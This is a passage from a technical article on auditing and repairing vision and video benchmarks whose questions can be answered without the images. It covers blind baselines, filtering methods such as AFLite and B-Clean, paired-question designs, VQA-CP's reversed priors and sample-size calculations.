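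Repeated runs on the unshuffled videos serve the same purpose. If the model loses about 80 correct answers and gains about 80 others between two of these runs, most of the changes after shuffling may be random too. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

The formula above assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions share a video, one confusing shuffle can change several answers at once. To account for this, Miller subtracts the average drop from each question's drop, adds up the remainders within each video and squares each total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of those squares, divided by n.

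On a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another, it changed the standard error by only 10%. If the correction doubled the standard error in the video example, the interval would widen to about −3 to 7 points.

Asking the model each question several times also reduces noise. In an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to easy, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Repeats can cut it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the benchmark. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting instead, since this changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more between questions.

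### Is every answer prior a flaw?

Even when an ablation result is clear, researchers may disagree about whether it shows a flaw. A text-only model has an advantage on questions such as "What color is the banana?" because it can learn from text that bananas are usually yellow. Some researchers would remove that advantage, while others see such knowledge as part of understanding the world.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* for the strict view that no single feature in a test of language understanding, such as one word, should help to predict the answer. If there are two possible answers, each should be right half the time among the examples that contain any given word.

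One of their examples is the word "amazing", which usually appears in positive film reviews. A program that sorts reviews for a website should use this pattern. But a competent reader also understands "amazing" in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a test can't show whether a model does if the word alone predicts the answer. By the same reasoning, a test of whether a model can see color needs enough green and brown bananas to make "yellow" a poor guess, even though most bananas are yellow.

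Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose question writers start from balanced examples but discard a fraction r of those that contain a certain word and have the answer "no". Among the remaining examples with that word, the share of "yes" answers is 1 / (2 − r). If r is 20%, that share is about 56%, however many examples the writers collect.

They test for such patterns by measuring how far a word's answers are from an even split:

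z = (observed share − expected share) / √(expected share × (1 − expected share) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the word. The 64 CV-Bench questions that mention books give z = 7. A word gives z = 6 if it appears in 10,000 yes/no questions and the answer to 53% of them is "yes". Both patterns are almost certainly real, but guessing from the first is right 94% of the time and guessing from the second only 53%. The auditor therefore needs to consider the size of a pattern as well as its z value. Testing thousands of words also requires a stricter threshold.

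In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that a correlation alone can't show which patterns are harmful. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" may both be common in positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Only "pizza" is irrelevant to the answer, and recognizing this requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that features that affect the answer, such as "amazing", are the more common kind in language tasks.

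*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues against removing every pattern. Balancing single words isn't enough, because a model can memorize pairs of words. But balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, neither switch predicts the answer alone. To balance the pairs too, a dataset builder would have to give every combination both answers equally often.

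They also argue that people need default assumptions because much of what they hear or read is incomplete. Someone who asks who the president is expects the current one, even without giving a year. "Yellow" is likewise a sensible guess for the color of a banana in a dim photograph. A model that learned never to make such guesses would be less useful.

These arguments are weaker against a balanced visual test than against balancing a model's training data, which is Schwartz and Stanovsky's main concern. A model can learn from ordinary photographs and then take a balanced test. A builder can also balance the answers for every possible question text without destroying the task, because the answer is still in the image. The switch problem would arise only if the builder balanced every combination of text and image.

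Hudson and Manning accept part of both views in GQA. They count real-world regularities among the flaws of earlier benchmarks, yet call an educated guess "a legitimate choice" when a model has no other information. They criticize benchmarks that deliberately use a different mix of answers in the test questions than in the training questions, since these may unfairly penalize models for learning real patterns. GQA instead evens out the answers only partly, by an amount the builder can adjust.

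A separate objection is that a model may not use a shortcut even when one is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a student whose practice questions contain giveaways. The student has to rely on the giveaways if half of each question is covered, but may still learn to solve the questions properly when they are fully visible.

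To test this, they trained a model on SNLI that scored 91% with both sentences, and a version that saw only the hypothesis scored 70%. They then took 300 examples that simple models had answered correctly and rewrote each premise so that the right answer changed, leaving the hypothesis and any giveaways in it the same. A model that relied on the hypothesis would have kept its old answers and failed most of these examples, but the full model got about 73% right.

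Srikanth and Rudinger describe the model's accuracy on edited examples as consistently above 70%, but it ranged from 42% to 90% depending on how the answer had changed. The fall from 91% to 73% may mean that the giveaways still influenced the model, or that the rewritten premises were harder. They conclude that a high text-only score is a warning sign that models might be ignoring the rest of the input, but does not prove that they are.

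Elazar and colleagues later found that whether full-input models ignore part of their input depends on the dataset. On MNLI, another inference dataset, the best hypothesis-only model scored 26 points above always choosing the most common label. Models trained on both sentences changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases when given a new premise. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models had even larger leads, of 32 to 71 points, yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the researchers swapped part of the input.

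Neither a strong text-only score nor the benchmark's ordinary score can show which models on a leaderboard use the shortcut. To tell a model that looks at the image from one that guesses the usual answer, the auditor needs images for which that answer is wrong.

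## Repairing a benchmark once shortcuts are found

Benchmark builders who find shortcuts can delete the affected questions, rebalance the answers, rewrite the questions or their options, or build sets of paired questions. Deleting usually takes the least work and pairing protects best against guessing from the text, but all four repairs have side effects.

| Repair | Main cost | Main side effects |
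|---|---|---|
| Delete questions | Little new work, but a smaller benchmark | The mix of questions changes, and wrong answer keys make up a larger share of what is left |
| Rebalance answers | Many deletions, or new questions to fill the gaps | The new balance may itself be predictable |
| Rewrite questions or distractors | Model runs, plus an expert's check of each question | New wording can add new cues or make questions harder for unrelated reasons |
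| Build paired questions | New images or videos that differ only in the relevant detail | The benchmark covers fewer kinds of question |

### Deleting in batches

A text-only probe gives each question a bias score s(x). Deleting all the highest-scoring questions at once can create a new answer pattern, because each deletion changes how common the remaining answers are.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions. The answer is 2 for 60 of them, 3 for 25 and 4 for 15, so always answering "2" scores 60%. If the builder deletes all 60 questions with the answer 2, always answering "3" scores 25/40, or 62.5%, which makes the problem slightly worse.

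Now suppose the builder deletes ten questions at a time, always from the answer that is most common at that point. After six batches, 10 questions have the answer 2, 15 have the answer 3, and 15 have the answer 4. The best constant answer scores 15/40, or 37.5%. Both methods leave 40 questions, but only rechecking after each batch reduces the shortcut.

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, works in batches like this. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to filter a collection of commonsense language puzzles:

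1. A model trains on a small part of the dataset, which the builder then discards. For WinoGrande, this took 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
2. The trained model turns each remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. A program splits these examples at random many times. Each time, it trains a simple classifier on one part and uses it to predict the answers in the other.
4. Each example gets a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were right.
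5. The program deletes a batch of the most predictable examples and returns to step 3. It stops when too few examples score above a chosen threshold or when the dataset reaches a minimum size.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, the language inference dataset whose hypotheses contain words that hint at the label. The language model RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original dataset and 62.6% on the filtered one. Filtering also cut the training examples from 550,000 to 92,000, but RoBERTa scored 88.3% when it trained on a random 92,000. The smaller training set therefore explains only about 4 points of the 30-point drop.

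When the researchers deleted the same number of examples in a single pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1%, almost ten points higher than after repeated filtering. They conclude that the repeated rounds matter. But the single-pass version also used one model instead of many classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from repetition.

AFLite can also delete good questions. People's accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed examples that were simply easy. AFLite's classifiers usually use the full input, so in a visual benchmark they could flag a sound question because the image makes the answer obvious.

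Iterative Bias Pruning, from Brown and colleagues, avoids this by using a probe that receives only the text. The builder chooses how many questions to delete in total, how many to delete per batch and what bias score is acceptable. In each round, a program retrains the probe, scores the remaining questions and deletes the batch with the highest scores. It stops early if no score is above the acceptable level.

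### VSI-Bench-Debiased and the random-removal control

Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a repaired version of VSI-Bench. They wrote separate filters by hand for each type of question, using statistics about the answers, instead of applying Iterative Bias Pruning. For example, one filter considered how close an object's size was to the average for its kind. The filters reduced the benchmark from 5,130 questions to 2,362.

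The researchers took the video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions and tested it on both versions. Its blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The lower blind score is unsurprising, since the filters targeted questions that are easy to answer blind. The growth in the vision gap, from 12.4 to 16.7 points, is more informative.

To check that this wasn't just an effect of having fewer questions, they ran a random-removal control, deleting the same number of questions at random. Over ten such deletions, the gap averaged 12.4 points, the same as for the full benchmark. The table also includes results from automated pruning with the random forest.

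| Method | Questions kept | Vision gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 5,130 | 12.4 points |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 points |
| Random removal | 2,362 | 12.4 points |
| Automated, same share of every question type | 2,360 | 14.1 points |
| Automated, as many of each type as the hand-written filters | 2,362 | 14.5 and 14.7 points (two runs) |
| Automated, 1,000 deletions without limits for each type | 4,130 | 12.4 points |

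Automated pruning widened the gap by about half as much as the hand-written filters did. The version with 1,000 deletions did no better than random removal, although the average bias score of the remaining questions kept falling as the program deleted more. The program deletes the questions with the highest bias scores, so a lower average is weak evidence that the repair worked.

The hand-written filters also changed what the benchmark measures. They deleted 324 of 378 medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 5 of 217 easy ones. The easy relative-direction questions rose from 4% of the benchmark to 9%. Brown and colleagues therefore describe VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate benchmark, not a replacement, and its scores aren't comparable with scores on the original.

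The changed mix of question types could in principle explain some of the wider gap, but not the automated version's 14.1-point gap, because that version removed the same share of every type. Removing questions at random at the same rate gave a gap of 12.2 points, so choosing them by bias score did make a difference.

The deleted questions still tested some use of the video. The published averages imply that the model scored about 64% on them with video and 56% without, a gain of about 9 points. The repaired benchmark still has shortcuts, since training on similar questions raised the model's score without video from 20.3% to 32.0%. The researchers didn't run their probe on the repaired version to look for new patterns.

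The effect also depends on the model. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, and by 4.3 for the model trained on similar questions. For five other models, the change was between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Cambrian-S and the specially trained model started with the highest blind scores, so they probably relied most on the patterns that the filters removed.

On MMMU, where the text-only probe had learned little, pruning had no clear effect. Brown and colleagues deleted 100 of the 900 validation questions, and the vision gap of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, moved from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Deleting 100 questions at random, repeated a thousand times, produced gaps between 4.6 and 8.8. A sound method should give this result when there is little to repair, but the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so a different model would have made a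 stronger test.

Different probes are also likely to remove different questions. On VSI-Bench, the language-model probe removed 200 questions and the random forest removed 1,000, but only 68 were in both groups. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39.

### Deleting every question that a model answers blind

B-Clean, the filter from the *Mirage* study, uses the compared models' own answers instead of bias scores. Asadi and colleagues run every model in a comparison without the images and delete each question that at least one gets right. They then compare the models on the remaining questions with the images. An optional step also deletes questions that a trained text-only model gets right, but they left it out of their tests.

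The filter deleted 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. The table shows each model's score with images before and after.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

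Lucky guesses could account for much of this deletion, so the share of deleted questions is a poor measure of how many were flawed. If three models guess independently and at random on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a five-option benchmark that had no shortcuts. With ten models, it would delete 89%.

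Repeating the blind test would reduce this problem. Suppose the filter ran each model ten times and deleted a question only if a model got it right at least six times. A model that guessed at random on each run would have less than a 1% chance of getting a five-option question right that often. Repetition helps less with a model that picks the same option on every run, since that option may be right by luck.

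Lucky guesses can't explain why the scores on MicroVQA fell so far. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) reports a random-guessing baseline of 22.0%. With only 240 questions, someone guessing at the 20% rate would score 15.4% or less about one time in twenty, so the shortfall could be chance. But a model that can read some of the images should score well above chance.

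One explanation is that the filter keeps only questions that each model got wrong without the image, so a model that gives the same answer with the image is wrong again. A model that ignored the images and never changed its answers would score 0% on the cleaned benchmark, not the 20% expected from guessing. If a model changes its answer on 40% of the remaining questions when it gets the image, and half of the new answers are right, it scores 20%, which looks like guessing even though the images helped.

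B-Clean therefore tends to keep questions whose text leads models toward a wrong answer. These questions are useful for testing whether a model can answer correctly when the text is misleading, but they aren't a representative sample of questions about microscope images. The effect varies in strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored almost the same on MMMU-Pro before and after cleaning.

Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean may miss some flawed questions, that its scores aren't absolute measures of ability and that nobody should compare them with the scores of models outside the cleaning process. An outside model would have an unfair advantage because the filter hasn't removed the questions that the model can answer blind. Adding a model to the comparison means filtering again and recalculating every score.

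They also report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the rankings on two of the three benchmarks, and they take this as a sign that answers given without vision had inflated the original rankings. The new leads are about five questions out of 428 and ten out of 514, too few to establish a new order. The more notable change is on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead.

### How the filtering model affects the result

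In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied these side effects on a larger scale. They used AFLite to filter the evaluation questions of four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, then tested all 18 on each filtered set.

Filtering with stronger models generally left harder questions. On the inference dataset MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where chance is 33%. The scores were then so close that a few questions could change the ranking, and the order of the models varied with the choice of filter.

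Models also did especially badly on questions filtered using the same base model. All but the weakest, which were already near the bottom of the ranking, dropped several places. Some weak models scored below chance, and Phang and colleagues suggest that the filter had kept questions that go against the simple rules those models rely on. The scores on the cleaned MicroVQA may have a similar cause.

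Five people labeled each example in MNLI and SNLI, and they agreed less about the examples that remained after filtering with stronger models. These examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

Filtering can concentrate mistakes in the answer key because when the key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked wrong and the filter keeps the question. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have the wrong key. A filter deletes 700 questions that models seem to get right, and only five of these have the wrong key. The other 25 are among the remaining 300 questions, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to about 8%. A builder should therefore have people check the remaining questions before publishing them.

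### Rewriting questions and distractors

Deletion also wastes the work that went into a question. Twelve biologists wrote the questions for MicroVQA, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each, so the 802 questions that B-Clean deleted took at least 400 hours of expert work. If the problem is in the answer options, a builder can replace those and keep the question.

Burgess and colleagues needed to do this because the biologists had written long answers in their own words. When a language model turned these into multiple-choice questions in the usual way, GPT-4o got 93% right without the images. General knowledge of biology was enough to rule out many distractors, and others were vaguer than the right answer.

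The researchers first converted 50 questions by hand, following the rules for medical exams, and used them to develop a better prompt. They then built a program called RefineBot. One language model answers a question and explains how it chose the answer. A second model rewrites the question and its distractors so that this method no longer works, and a third checks that the meaning hasn't changed. These steps repeat until the first model answers incorrectly, a rewrite fails the check, or the program reaches a set number of attempts.

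For example, if the first model rules out a distractor because it describes a process on the surface of a virus and the question is about the inside, the second model can replace that distractor with one describing a process inside the virus. Finally, the biologists checked the questions they had written, spending about five minutes on each and roughly 87 hours in total.

Accuracy fell sharply between the exam-style version and the final one, from 81.6% to 52.8% for OpenAI's o1 and from 79.7% to 46.8% for GPT-4o. Burgess and colleagues take these drops as evidence that RefineBot works. It clearly made the questions harder, but confusing or ambiguous wording would also lower the scores. Accuracy without images is a better test of whether shortcuts remain. GPT-5.1 later answered 43.8% of the final questions correctly without images, about twice the chance level, so either rewriting had not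 removed all the shortcuts or newer models had found others.

Rewriting can also disadvantage the models used to do it. RefineBot used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Burgess and colleagues report that these two models and their smaller versions lost the most accuracy. GPT-4o lost 41% of its earlier score, compared with 35% for o1. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 37.1%, slightly less than Pixtral Large (37.8%), which was not used in the rewriting. The evidence of unfairness is therefore stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude.

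### Paired questions

In a paired design, the same question comes with two similar images that have different answers. *Yin and Yang* (2015) used this method for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes. The two scenes in a pair typically differ in only one or two objects. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that always giving the most common answer gets about half of these questions right but never gets both answers in a pair right.

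*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced VQA v2, which does the same with photographs and a wider range of answers. One model trained on the original, unbalanced data gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs, so at least one of the two answers was wrong. It got both images right in 13.5% of pairs. After training on the balanced data, it repeated its answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

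VQA v2's usual score gives credit for each question separately. A text-only model can still earn credit by being right about one image in a pair, which helps explain how one scored 44.3% on VQA v2 in Hessel and Lee's study. To get the full benefit of pairing, a builder has to give credit only when a model answers every question in a set correctly.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 600 sets of two short videos and two questions. The two videos in a set show the same people, objects and background but differ in what happens over time. For example, in one video a girl walking in a park speeds up, and in the other she slows down. The questions are "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?" Each question has opposite answers for the two videos, and a model gets credit for the set only if all four answers are right.

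A random guesser has a 1/2 chance of getting each two-option question right, so the chance of getting all four questions in a set right is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. The table gives the chance levels for other designs, calculated the same way.

| Set | Random guessing | Blind model that never varies its answer |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question, two images | (1/2)² = 25% | 0% |
| One four-option question, two images | (1/4)² = 6.25% | 0% |
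| Two yes/no questions, two videos | (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% | 0% |

Patterns in the wording can't raise a blind model's expected score above 6.25%. Without the videos, the model receives the same input both times a question comes up. If it answers "yes" with probability p each time, its chance of correctly answering "yes" for one video and "no" for the other is p × (1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For two questions, the limit is 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%. The more strongly the wording pushes the model toward one answer, the lower its expected score.

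GPT-5's results fit this reasoning:

| What GPT-5 received | Single questions right | Complete sets right |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| No video | 47.3% | 1.5% |

People got 98.2% of the sets right, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 48.2%. Li and colleagues say that models' much higher scores on single questions often come from shortcuts. Their tests don't support this for GPT-5, which scored close to 50% on single questions without the video, with one frame and with shuffled frames. Guessing is a simpler explanation, because a model that solved about 43% of the sets and tossed a coin for each question in the rest would get 46% of complete sets and 71% of single questions right.

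The chance level also depends on the model answering each question separately. If it received both videos and both questions about the girl together, it could work out that the four answers depend on one fact. A single guess would then get all four right half the time. A script should therefore send each combination of video and question in a new conversation.

Pairing doesn't rule out cues in the images either. In the earlier "photo" and "picture" example, a model could get every pair right by comparing the wording with the border. Keeping the two images or videos as similar as possible leaves fewer such cues.

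This similarity takes a lot of work to achieve. People recorded 57.7% of TimeBlind's videos for the purpose, and software simulations produced another 18.3%. Two annotators reviewed each set, which took 62.2 hours in total, or about six minutes per set. The videos last eight and a half seconds on average and every question has two options, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can follow a long video or explain what happened.

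### When the repair becomes a new shortcut

Rebalancing can mean evening out the answers within a benchmark, as AGQA 2.0 did for each time phrase. VQA-CP (CP stands for "changing priors") instead makes the most common answers differ between the training and test questions, so a model can't succeed by repeating the common training answers.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe how one benchmark's builders re-split the VQA v2 questions. The builders sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped the questions of each type by answer, and assigned whole groups at random to training or testing. As a result, answers that were common for a type in training tended to be rare in the test, and vice versa.

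Reversing which answers are common between the training and test sets creates a new shortcut. Suppose 90% of the training answers to "Is there" questions are "yes", while 90% of the test answers are "no". A program that always gives the answer that was less common in training scores 90% on those test questions without using the images.

Teney and colleagues tested a similar rule on VQA-CP. Their program picked answers at random, favoring those that had been rarer in training. It got 83.25% of the yes/no questions and 49.30% of the number questions right, more than any published method they compared it with. It got almost none of the other questions right, because they have too many possible answers.

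They also took an ordinary trained model and replaced its top-ranked answer with its second-ranked one. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82% on the test set, but fell from 79% to 44% on questions held out from the training data. The test accuracy rose because the usual answers were wrong in that test, not because the model had become better at using images.

Many published methods had benefited from this reversal, some by design and others by accident. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers used the test questions to choose their settings. This favored any setting that pushed a model away from common training answers.

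Researchers also checked that their methods still worked under normal conditions, but usually by training a new model on VQA v2. Because VQA v2 has more balanced answers, this check can hide a loss of accuracy. Teney and colleagues showed this with a training method that penalizes a model for answering correctly when given a random image. At the penalty strength that gave the best overall test score, the method lowered accuracy on held-out yes/no questions from 79.5% to 64.2%. When they trained on VQA v2 instead, it lowered accuracy by only about one point.

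One recommendation for VQA-CP is to set aside 8,000 training questions and test the same trained model on both these and the official test set. A method that only reverses the usual answers will then lose on one set what it gains on the other. Another is to concentrate on questions with answers other than "yes", "no" or a number, because these are much harder to guess correctly.

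## Designing for wider coverage and reporting the audit

Builders can avoid much of this repair work if they plan the audit before they write the questions. They can draw a grid with a row for each ability they want to test and a column for each ablation, then predict how the score should change in each cell.

### A grid of abilities and ablations

This is a possible grid for a video benchmark. "Objects only" means the model gets only a list of the objects in the video.

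| Ability | Example question | No video | Objects only | One frame | Shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Which of these animals appears? | Chance | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Relations | Is the cup to the left of the laptop? | Chance | Chance | Little change | Little change |
| Order | Did she sit down before or after drinking? | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
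| Duration | Did washing or drying take longer? | Chance | Chance | Chance | Little change |
| Cause | Why did the glass fall? | Chance | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The "little change" cells serve as controls. If shuffling the frames lowers the score on object questions, the shuffled video is probably confusing the model. A model can still answer duration questions after shuffling by counting how many frames show each activity. The effect on questions about causes is harder to predict, since a single frame of a cat beside a broken glass gives a strong hint. For those cells, the builder can set a maximum score in advance.

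To find missing rows, shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on similar questions until it scores 90%, then asking what that model still couldn't do.

The predictions matter because an ablation can count against one benchmark and be irrelevant to another. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. Models were given only the options, then the questions too, then the answers to other questions, then a single frame or captions, and then shuffled frames or a tenth of the video. A benchmark failed if the score on any of these tests came within 5 points of the score a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got with the full video.

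Only 38 benchmarks passed every test, but 53 passed all the tests relevant to what they claim to measure. The additional 15 had failed because models did well with shuffled or shortened videos, but none of these benchmarks was mainly about time.

Under their rule, a benchmark can fail even if nobody has found a shortcut. When the reference model scores near chance even with the full video, almost any attack will come within 5 points. TempCompass failed the options-only test, but the reference model scored only 42% on it, while the small model Molmo2-4B scored 72.8% in Rahman's tests. Song and colleagues attributed 57% of the TempCompass errors they examined to problems with the test protocol. With Claude Opus 5 as the reference model, 48 benchmarks passed every test instead of 38. A builder should therefore check that the full-video score is well above chance before interpreting the other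 columns.

### Why guarding against one shortcut is not enough

VQA-CP changes which answers are common for each question type, so it tests for only one shortcut. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS, which tests for nine. These shortcuts rely on the question type, a keyword, an object in the image, or combinations of these.

The researchers pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and split them at random into 461,124 for training, 32,723 for validation and 164,264 for an ordinary test. They then built a special test set for each cue:

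1. A program labels each question with its cue. For the keyword, it picks the word most strongly associated with the right answer.
2. It groups the test questions that share a cue, such as all those with the keyword "banana".
3. It measures how evenly the answers are spread within each group, using entropy divided by its maximum possible value. A result below 0.9 marks the group as unbalanced.
4. From each unbalanced group, it takes the questions with rare answers. An answer is rare if it has fewer than 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer.

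Suppose a group has 100 questions about bananas, and the answer is "yellow" for 70, "green" for 20 and "brown" for 10. The evenness score is 0.73, so the group is unbalanced. The average is 33.3 questions per answer and the limit is 40. "Green" and "brown" are each below the limit, so their 30 questions go into the special set. A model that always outputs "yellow" gets all 30 wrong.

The nine sets each contain between 9,249 and 42,806 questions. The table compares UpDn, a standard model, with two versions trained to avoid shortcuts and with LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text.

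| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS ordinary test | Average of the nine special sets | Special sets on which it beat UpDn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.57% | 65.20% | 46.80% | |
| UpDn with LMH | 52.01% | 56.89% | 45.85% | 3 |
| UpDn with SSL | 57.59% | 64.81% | 45.62% | 0 |
| LXMERT | 47.19% | 72.21% | 53.70% | 9 |

LMH, which targets the link between question type and answer, raised the VQA-CP score by more than 10 points. On VQA-VS, it gained less than a point on three of the nine sets and lost up to 3.15 points on the other six. SSL did best on VQA-CP but lost accuracy on all nine VQA-VS sets. LXMERT, which has no special protection against shortcuts, did best on all nine.

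Part of SSL's apparent advantage came from using the test questions to choose between versions of the model. On VQA-VS, SSL beat UpDn by 0.24 points on average when Si and colleagues chose this way, but lost by 1.18 points when they used ordinary validation questions.

VQA-VS also introduces a new cue, because each special set leaves out the usual answers. In the banana example, always answering "green" scores 67%. Si and colleagues argue that their design is hard to exploit because it leaves the training data unchanged, but someone who knows how they built the sets could still write a rule that avoids the usual answers. That rule would do badly on the ordinary test, so researchers should report both scores. The nine sets overlap. For example, 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object set, so good results on both are not independent evidence.

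*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of research on language models, cites evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others.

If a benchmark comes with training data, the builder can also separate typical examples from exceptions. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) trained a language model on MNLI, a text inference dataset, and tested it on examples that a hypothesis-only model found hard. It scored 79.7% after training on all the data and 68.2% after training only on examples that fit the usual patterns. Training on a random subset of the same size also gave 79.7%, so the drop came from removing the exceptions. They argue that the alternative, filtering the training data, leaves subtle patterns in place and makes them harder to study.

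### How many questions each ability needs

Every row in the grid needs enough questions for a useful score. For independent questions, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. The margin is widest at 50% accuracy:

| Questions per ability | Margin at 50% accuracy | Total for 5 abilities | Total for 20 abilities |
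|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 500 | 2,000 |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,067 | ±3.0 points | 5,335 | 21,340 |

With 2,000 questions, a builder can measure accuracy on each of 20 abilities to within about 10 percentage points, or on each of five abilities to within about 5 points, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions per ability.

The formula is less reliable for small categories. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model gets all 20 questions in a category right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which the paper recommends for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%.

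Pruning can leave a category too small to use. When Brown and colleagues cut VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction from 378 to 54, the margin of error grew from 5.0 to 13.3 percentage points. A builder should set a minimum size for each category before pruning and write new questions for any category that falls below it.

Builders also need to allow for how many questions a strict filter removes. Song and colleagues deleted any question that a small model got right in at least one of five tests, such as seeing only the text or seeing the frames shuffled. This removed 76% of the distinct questions. At that rate, a builder who wants 400 questions per ability has to start with about 1,670 for each. As with B-Clean, lucky guesses could explain much of this, since five random guesses on a four-option question include a right answer 76% of the time.

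Similar questions add less information than their number suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared sets of 100 math word problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. A standard formula estimates how many independent questions a set is worth:

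effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per template or video, and ρ measures how alike a model's results are on questions from the same template or video. Suppose 400 questions come evenly from 40 videos, so m is 10, and ρ is 0.2. They give about as much information as 143 independent questions, so the margin of error is 8.2 points instead of the 4.9 points for 400 independent questions.

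Qiu estimated a ρ of 0.74 for the math templates but only about 0.03 for coding tasks grouped by software project. The ρ for a visual template may be closer to either figure, depending on how much the images vary, so a builder should measure it in a pilot. Correcting the margin afterward doesn't fully solve the problem, because with only 10 templates, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time rather than 95%.

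### Choosing the format

**Multiple choice or open answers.** Multiple choice has a known chance level and is easy to score, but the options alone can reveal the answer. Song and colleagues found that models given only the options scored significantly above chance on 78 of the 115 benchmarks. On ExAct, which asks for expert comments on physical skills, Claude Opus 5 answered 240 of 300 questions correctly using only the options. In one question about a basketball shot, the correct option was the only one that said "participant" instead of "player".

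Open answers make lucky guesses less likely, but a judge has to decide whether each one is right. Even on the multiple-choice benchmark MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues found 229 answers that a language-model judge and a simple script scored differently. All came from GPT-5 nano, which often answered in ordinary prose. Benchmark builders who use open answers should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

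Generating questions from templates is cheap and makes it easy to balance answers and create matching pairs, but the scene graph limits which questions the templates can produce. People can write questions about things like motives and causes, but paying them costs much more. One compromise is to use templates for questions about relations and order, and human writers for questions about causes.

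**Public or private test questions.** Outsiders can find mistakes and shortcuts in public questions, but developers can train on them. Keeping questions private prevents direct memorization, but readers then have to trust the builder's audit. Models can still learn patterns that the private questions share with public examples, as Brown and colleagues showed by training on similar questions. A builder who keeps a private set should give independent auditors access to it and publish a sample of questions made the same way.

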